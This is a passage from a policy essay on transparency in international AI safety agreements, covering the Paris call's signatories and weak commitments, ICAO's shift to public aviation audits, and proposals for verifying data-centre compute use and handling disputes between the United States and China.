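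Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but the declaration does not specify to whom. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), drawing on a statement from the French presidency, describes this as a promise to inform the public. A developer could read the promise more narrowly and inform only a regulator.

The declaration's language on incidents is weaker still. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, between companies, between governments or between the two. They also see value in exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The declaration sets no deadline and names no recipient, so it would not have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia any sooner. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, which might make it easier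 for them to warn each other next time.

Governments made a firmer promise to give whistleblowers secure, confidential channels for raising concerns about severe risks without fear of retaliation. This confidentiality protects the whistleblower rather than the company. An employee could use such a channel to tell officials about a bad test result that the employer had classed as sensitive.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* notes that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable and no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. The repository illustrates his point,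 because nobody is responsible for checking it for omissions.

The published versions differ by one word. In both the Dutch government's version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out verification. Canada posted its version about an hour before the French presidency did, so it may have used an earlier draft. The difference matters little in practice, since no version explains what anyone would verify or how.

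### Counting the signatories

News reports gave different numbers of signatories, mainly because governments were still updating the list.

| List | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister of Canada, 9 November | Six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
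| Government.nl, 10 November | Nine: the same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | Nine: the same companies without Sakana AI |

Nine companies are on both lists. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is only on the earlier one, and neither government explained the change. Some reports mentioned seven companies, which according to ABC Color was the number whose executives attended the meeting, in person or by video. The Canadian list also has four civil society signatories, including LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation.

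Stanciuc and BetaKit both reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Their reasons may have differed. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, so the United States had a chance to sign. ABC Color does not list China among the participants, and China may not have been invited.

### Washington and the G7 group

The United States had already turned down a more substantial French proposal. France, which held the 2026 presidency of the G7 group of large democracies, wanted a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that she had sought agreement at two ministerial meetings, in September and October, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety*, which relays reporting by Politico Europe. The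 United States would not join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. France published a summary in its own name on 20 October and planned to return to the subject in December.

An anonymous White House official gave Politico Europe a different explanation, calling the French plan vague and saying the administration worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

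Neither account mentions trade secrets or intelligence. The United States could still have worried about them, since many of the leading developers are American and a group that shared incident reports would have learned a lot about their failures. Governments do not always give their real reasons for refusing, as the history of arms inspections shows. But a simpler explanation also fits what the official said. The American administration resists international regulation of AI in general, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, another account of Politico's reporting. The article also reports that Britain wants a safety pact at the 2027 summit of the G20, a larger group of major economies, and would need both American and Chinese approval for it.

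### Whether secrecy affects who takes part

The Paris call lets signatories withhold whatever they consider sensitive, so fear of disclosure should not have been the main obstacle to signing it. The United States and Google still did not sign, which suggests that something else mattered too, such as the value of signing, the politics of the event or a dislike of outside rules.

Fear of disclosure is a poor explanation for Google's absence from the Paris call. Google signed the European code in 2025 and so agreed to give the AI Office nearly unredacted reports, a much greater disclosure than anything in the Paris call. Signing the code gave Google a simpler way to comply with a law that would bind it anyway, while joining the Paris call would have brought it mostly goodwill. This fits the earlier rule that a company weighs the benefits of taking part against the burden and the risk of a leak.

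Meta signed neither, saying in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The same confidentiality article would have protected both companies' information, so it cannot explain why Google signed and Meta refused, unless Meta trusted the article less or had more to hide.

The testing institutes' experience partly supports the argument that confidentiality attracts participants. Developers lend them valuable unreleased models and would surely be less willing to do so if the institutes passed the models on. But OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with both the American institute, CAISI, and the British one, even though the British institute often names the models when it publishes results. CAISI could therefore probably name more of the models it tests without losing access to them. The British institute may find it easier to publish because it leaves out the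 results that worry developers most, but readers cannot check whether it does. None of these institutes publishes raw data from its tests of unreleased models, so their experience cannot show how many developers would still cooperate if they did.

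## What can be published while raw data stay secret

Aviation shows how governments behave when an international inspectorate starts publishing what it used to keep secret. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards for pilots, airlines and aircraft. Member states enforce the standards at home, and ICAO audits how well they do so.

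### How aviation safety audits became public

In 1995 some governments complained that ICAO could not tell whether its members met their obligations. According to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, the agency responded with a voluntary programme that gave results only to the state assessed. ICAO made 67 assessments in two years, enough to cover just over a third of its members, and found safety problems worldwide.

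Civil aviation directors called for mandatory audits in 1997, and ICAO's Assembly approved them in 1998. Blumenkron (2009), in *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight*, counts 41 states that argued for releasing audit information. Another 53, all African, supported mandatory audits but wanted the findings kept confidential. The Assembly endorsed "greater transparency" without specifying how much.

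| Period | Who took part | Who saw the results |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Volunteers | The assessed state |
| From 1999 | All members | The audited state; other governments saw a summary |
| From 2005 | All members | All member governments saw the full report |
| From March 2008 | All members | The public saw at least a chart, if the state consented |

By August 2001 ICAO had audited 180 states, or 97 per cent of its members. But by July 2004, 36 of the audited states had made too little progress on their plans to correct the problems the audits found, and France proposed publishing the reports in full. After six major fatal accidents in August and September 2005, the president of ICAO's Council called for a special conference. *No room for complacency* (Kotaite 2006) describes the accidents as a reminder of weaknesses that the audits had been finding since 1999.

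The conference met in March 2006. FlightGlobal reported that some developing countries wanted only governments to see the results, because they feared publication would hurt their airlines or tourism. Kotaite offered them two years to improve before publication, and said 24 states had already agreed to publish. ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006) announced the deal, under which ICAO would name any state that still refused to publish on 23 March 2008.

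When AVIONEWS published *ICAO*, a review of 2006, 86 of ICAO's 189 members had consented to publication. On 28 March 2008, ICAO named six that had not: Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe. By 16 July, every state ICAO had audited had agreed to publish at least some information.

The six gave way within 110 days, which suggests naming them worked. It is harder to tell whether publication made flying safer. ICAO says states fixed problems faster when results were more open, but it gives no figures and has an interest in praising its own programme. Blumenkron lists 26 states that ICAO had not audited or not followed up by March 2006, but only nine by July 2008. Two of the 17 that left the list had only been given a date for an audit, and others had received help from ICAO. The list also measures cooperation with auditors, which is only indirectly related to accidents.

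### Did secrecy bring the states in?

Confidentiality may have helped at the start. Blumenkron says its purpose was to build trust between ICAO and the states it audited, and the African governments' position in 1998 suggests that many cared about it. On its website, ICAO attributes the mandatory programme to the initial success of the voluntary one.

However, nearly all states took part only after the audits became compulsory. ICAO paid for them from its regular budget, and every state signed the same agreement, so none could feel singled out. The United States had also been assessing foreign regulators since the early 1990s and restricting airlines from countries that failed, which gave governments another reason to cooperate. No comparable group of states faced public audits from the start, so the history cannot show how many would have refused them.

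States already in the aviation audit programme stayed when their results became public. They might not stay in an AI agreement, because the United States and China could each keep building AI outside it, whereas a state that left the aviation system would put its international flights at risk. Aviation audits also mostly reveal that a regulator lacks inspectors or proper laws, which is embarrassing but of little use to an enemy. The closest equivalent in AI would be a published judgement on how well a state polices its laboratories, without the chip logs.

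ICAO withholds more dangerous information from the public, such as the detailed findings of the airport and airline security audits it has conducted since 2002. It keeps these secret because an attacker could use them to find the airport with the weakest screening. Accident investigators publish a final report with their reasoning, but international rules restrict the use of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings for other purposes. Pilots would be less frank if they expected their words to be broadcast on the news or used in court. A national authority can still release such records if it decides the benefit outweighs the harm.

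### What an AI secretariat could open

An AI secretariat could publish its reasoning while protecting the raw data, as accident investigators do. It could also publish its methods, error rates, disagreements among its staff, and some record of how it handled the data.

Publishing the methods would let outside specialists find mistakes in the sampling rules or software before the secretariat accused anyone. The specialists still would not know whether the staff had followed the rules in a particular case.

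Publishing the secretariat's methods can help states cheat, but random checks would reduce that advantage. Suppose the secretariat announces that it ignores up to 200,000 unexplained chip-hours a month at any one site. A state could then spread a forbidden run over 350 sites and keep each just below the limit. But if the secretariat also examined a random 1 per cent of apparently clean sites, it would have a 97 per cent chance of examining at least one of the 350 (1 − 0.99^350). The state could know this rule and still not know which sites to clean up. Cipher designers have long made a similar assumption, that the enemy knows the method and lacks only the key. The secretariat would have to keep its random choices secret, along with any weakness it had not yet repaired.

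The secretariat could publish its error rates to help outsiders judge how reliable its findings are, assuming it reports them honestly. It could measure these rates by mixing dummy cases with known answers into its analysts' work, as the chemical weapons inspectorate does with control samples. If the analysts examined 60 innocent cases and accused nobody, the secretariat could say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of false accusations was below about 5 per cent. To claim a rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence, it would need about 300 innocent cases with no accusations. These tests would not reveal political bias in a real dispute or show whether analysts could detect a method of cheating that nobody had thought to include.

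Published reasons let journalists and rival governments check details such as dates against outside evidence, but these readers cannot rule out that the staff left out an inconvenient record. Publishing dissent would reduce that worry because readers would learn, for example, that two of nine analysts had blamed a faulty meter, and why, although they still would not know who was right. Governments might also order their own nationals to dissent every time, so an analyst's view would be more informative if it went against their own government's position.

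Handling records show who opened a file, when they opened it and when the secretariat deleted it. They mainly reassure the inspected party, which should see them in full. The public could receive yearly totals instead, because a detailed log would reveal which sites the staff suspected. No log can show that a reader did not memorise a figure, and an ordinary file register would not have revealed the eavesdropping equipment reported in Iraq.

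### Daley's two proposals

Daley wants to limit what the secretariat can learn. His first proposal is to build filterability, the separation of evidence from secrets, into each data channel. The designers would specify the adversaries, then test what the channel leaked when someone queried it repeatedly or combined its answers with other data. The secretariat would keep data for a limited time and give the inspected party proof of how it had handled them.

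Repeated questions can expose secret data even if each answer is only yes or no. Suppose a rival could choose any figure and ask whether a training run exceeded it. Each question could halve the range of possible sizes, so ten questions could narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. An agreement could prevent this by fixing one threshold and one reporting date in advance.

Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says this work does not show that a whole regime could withstand a hostile state. The channel also cannot stop intelligence agencies from learning the same secrets elsewhere.

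Daley's second proposal addresses disputes over what the monitors might miss. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, opponents could stress the assumptions that made it easiest to hide an explosion in a cavity, and supporters could point to how hard that would be in practice. Daley expects the same dispute over how large a secret training run the monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

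He suggests that researchers test the monitoring system against cheating methods the parties have agreed on beforehand. The researchers would disclose their funding, have others repeat the tests, and report confidence intervals. The jointly trusted panel would do the most sensitive tests. It might report only that the system caught 182 of 200 hidden runs, which implies a true detection rate of roughly 86 to 94 per cent. Legislators could use this result to judge the remaining risk without cheats learning how the other 18 runs escaped detection.

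Daley admits that this fails if the parties do not trust the panel. His precedent is a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, but he thinks AI needs much shorter cycles. These cycles could start as unofficial exercises. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the US–China dialogue agreed in September has no verification mechanism, but the two governments would not need one to test equipment together on dummy workloads.

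### Checking a claim without seeing the workload

The 2025 proposals by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues both try to check what a data centre did without showing the verifier its code, data or model. Baker and colleagues divide the job into checking declared work and looking for undeclared work. For declared work, a check could go like this:

1. The operator declares a training job and hands over hashes of its code, its data and saved copies of the model at regular intervals.
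2. The verifier picks one interval at random.
3. A small, sealed group of computers that both sides trust loads the saved copy from the start of the interval, repeats the training, and tests whether it arrives at the saved copy from the end.
4. Power meters or other sensors estimate how much computing the whole site did, which the verifier needs for compute accounting.
5. The sealed computers release only an agreed answer, such as "consistent" or "inconsistent".

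Baker and colleagues also describe security features inside the AI chips themselves, which could log what the chips did for confidential analysis.

Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder check that avoids the code altogether by limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, with enough bandwidth to send text to users but too little for the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and keep watching them, but they would not need to know what the chips were running. Training methods that need less communication would make this limit less useful.

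Much of the rest is unfinished. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to tell from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job, and how to spot code written to fool a partial rerun. Engineers also need better estimates of how much power a given job should use. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. For example, if a chip reports its own location, someone who extracted its secret key could make it report a false one.

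Even if all this worked, the parties would have to trust the equipment instead of the inspectors. The operator must believe that the sealed computers do not leak its model, and the verifier must believe that they do not give false answers. Each side must therefore be able to inspect the chips, the software and the building, as Harack and colleagues' principle of transparent infrastructure allows. Baker and colleagues propose open hardware designs and methods for comparing a scanned chip with its published design. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

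Random inspection helps, but it can easily miss tampering that affects only a few devices. Suppose the parties buy 100 monitoring devices and take 20 of them apart. If somebody has tampered with five, the parties have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If somebody has tampered with just one, the chance is 20 per cent, and one may be enough to steal a model.

Daley adds that a cryptographic proof can limit what a check reveals, but it cannot settle who should judge ambiguous evidence or how much risk a government should accept.

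### Choosing the readers

When the result of a sealed check is ambiguous, people may have to read the underlying records. The firm in the earlier example would tolerate up to 133 readers, assuming that each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year. But an analyst nominated by Beijing would do more to convince Beijing than another member of staff would, and might also be more likely to pass an American firm's secrets to Beijing.

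Suppose that analysts named by a rival government each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking, ten times that of each staff member. If 100 staff can read the file, the firm could accept only three such analysts while keeping the risk of a leak below 12.5 per cent. If the secretariat cut staff readers to 50, the firm could accept eight. These percentages are invented, but the trade-off is real, and it favours cutting some staff access to make room for outsiders.

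The parties could also choose analysts whom both can tolerate. Each government might nominate ten people, including citizens of other countries, and strike up to five of the other's nominees. A lottery could then pick the panel from those who remain. The panel could read the records only for a disputed case, inside the data centre and without phones or copying equipment. These limits would reduce how much each analyst could steal.

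### Who would see what

For the hypothetical US–China agreement, these ideas suggest different rules for different data. The table also uses tiered access (some readers see more detail than others), delayed release and statistical noise (small random changes to published figures).

| Data | Harm if disclosed | Value of outside scrutiny | Who sees the raw data | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
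| Chip inventory | Medium: reveals sensitive sites | High: others can compare it with chip sales | Secretariat and both governments | National totals and unexplained losses |
| Interconnection | Medium: reveals cluster design | Medium | Secretariat; panel in a dispute | Number of sites above the agreed limit |
| Utilisation | Medium, rising as records accumulate | High: shows whether a large run was possible | Secretariat; panel in a dispute | Unexplained chip-hours by country, late and with noise |
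| Network traffic | Severe: may contain code or parts of a model | Medium: few people can interpret it | Operator and sealed equipment; panel in a dispute | Number of checks, failures and explanations |
| Workload records | Severe: reveal training methods | High in a dispute | Operator and sealed equipment; panel in a dispute | Whether the run broke the threshold, with reasons |
| Test results | Varies: some describe dangerous abilities | High: others can repeat some tests | Secretariat; panel in a dispute | A list of every test, with results or the reason for withholding them |
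| Incident reports | High until someone fixes the flaw | High: others can avoid the same failure | Both governments and the secretariat | A description after the fix, or a notice of delay |

The inventory row is the most debatable. A government might refuse to give its rival the addresses of military data centres, and then only the secretariat could hold them. Noise in the published figures would also have to be small compared with the threshold, or it could hide a violation from outsiders. The secretariat would use the exact figures for its own finding.

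### Keeping summaries honest

Everything in the last column is a summary, and whoever writes a summary can slant it. In ICAO's audits, for example, each state decided whether to publish a full report or a one-page chart, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). The foundation considered it an open question how well these disclosures served accountability. States could also choose which of two rounds of audits to publish, and Blumenkron says they generally picked the one that made them look better.

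Letting states publish only the better of two audit scores can greatly raise the published average. If every state's score in each audit were a random number from 0 to 100, the average score would be 50. If each state published only its better score, the published average would be about 67, even though no regulator had improved.

Summaries can also be out of date. The first audit results that ICAO published came from audits in 1999 to 2001 and follow-up visits up to 2004, although some states added comments with updates to the autumn of 2006 (Flight Safety Foundation (2007)). Between the audit and publication, a state could have fixed its system or let it deteriorate.

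An AI agreement could prevent most of this by taking the choice away from the inspected party. The secretariat would fill in the same form for every site, date every figure and list each piece of evidence it withheld, with the reason. The Paris call's planned repository lacks such a list. Each year, the outside panel could compare a random selection of summaries with the raw data and publish how many were misleading. Governments could still weaken the form by negotiating away its most revealing questions before the agreement began.

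### How to challenge a finding

A state that disputes a finding needs a way to contest it without going public. ICAO gives audited states time to comment before it publishes, but its timetable allows 270 days for the whole process: 90 for the interim report, 60 for the state's reply, 60 for the final report, 30 for further comments and 30 for publication. That is three times as long as the 90-day training run in the earlier example. When ICAO finds an immediate danger, it notifies the state within 15 days.

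Daley wants a rapid challenge process because a finding is of little use as a warning once somebody has trained the model and copied it. The following timetable is one possibility:

| Day | Step | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secretariat gives the accused state its provisional finding, its reasons and a list of the evidence | Nothing yet |
| 10 | The accused state accepts the finding, explains the evidence or challenges the finding | Whether it has lodged a challenge |
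| 12 | A lottery picks five analysts from the agreed list | Their names, unless this would endanger them |
| 35 | The panel finishes examining the records and any relevant staff dissent | Nothing yet |
| 45 | The panel issues its decision | Upheld, rejected or unresolved, with reasons, dissents and the types of evidence withheld |

Closer monitoring of the site would begin on day 0, but no penalties would apply until the decision. If the panel missed its deadline, the secretariat would publish its own finding and mark it as unreviewed, so that nobody could suppress a finding by delaying the panel. A state could refuse to show the panel its records, but the published decision would record the refusal.

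The other party should be able to challenge an all-clear in the same way. Otherwise the procedure would correct false accusations but not missed violations. But a government could use challenges to seek secrets, so the agreement might allow each side four challenges a year and let only the panel see the disputed records.

In the Douma case, a panel like this could have compared the three engineering studies with Ian Henderson's assessment even if the studies had stayed confidential. For the AI agreement, the hardest step may be getting Washington and Beijing to agree, before any dispute, on a list of analysts whom both would allow into their data centres.
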